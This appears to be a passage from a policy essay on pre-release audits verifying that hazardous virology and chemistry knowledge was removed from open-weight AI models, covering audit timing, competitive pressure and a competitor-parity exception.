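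Evaluators also need to be able to publish on time. For models already on the market, the EU code generally lets developers delay publication of evaluators' findings by up to 30 business days. If the same delay applied to a pre-release audit, the public could have the weights for six weeks before learning that the removal had failed, so the specimen requires the result to be public by release day.

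### If competitors don't wait

The finished model waits only six working days for the audit, or eight calendar days if the period includes one weekend. Eight days is about 14% of the 59 days between Z.ai's releases of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. A failed audit would delay the release further, because the developer would have to repeat the removal and then wait four weeks, or 47% of that interval, for a full new audit.

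Some critics of Anthropic's plans think a single country can't slow down long enough without an international agreement. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. The same post estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. That is a serious objection to relying on short delays to control superintelligent AI. A removal audit has a much narrower purpose, and six working days would be enough for its final stage.

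The audit would protect hardly anyone if a competitor published an equally capable model with the virology knowledge intact. The EU code already drops its security requirements for models less capable than one whose weights are public. A release condition could include a similar exception, letting the developer publish without claiming that the knowledge was removed if a comparable open-weight model already scores well on the same private questions. The institute should decide whether the exception applies, because a developer in a hurry will tend to judge its competitors' models comparable.

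The exception should cover only knowledge that the rival model has been shown to have. If a competitor's model is good at virology but poor at chemistry, a developer that claims to have removed both would still have to wait for the chemistry audit. Laws covering every developer above a certain capability, or hosting sites that accepted only audited weights, would reduce the pressure to use the exception. Neither would constrain a foreign developer that hosts its own files.
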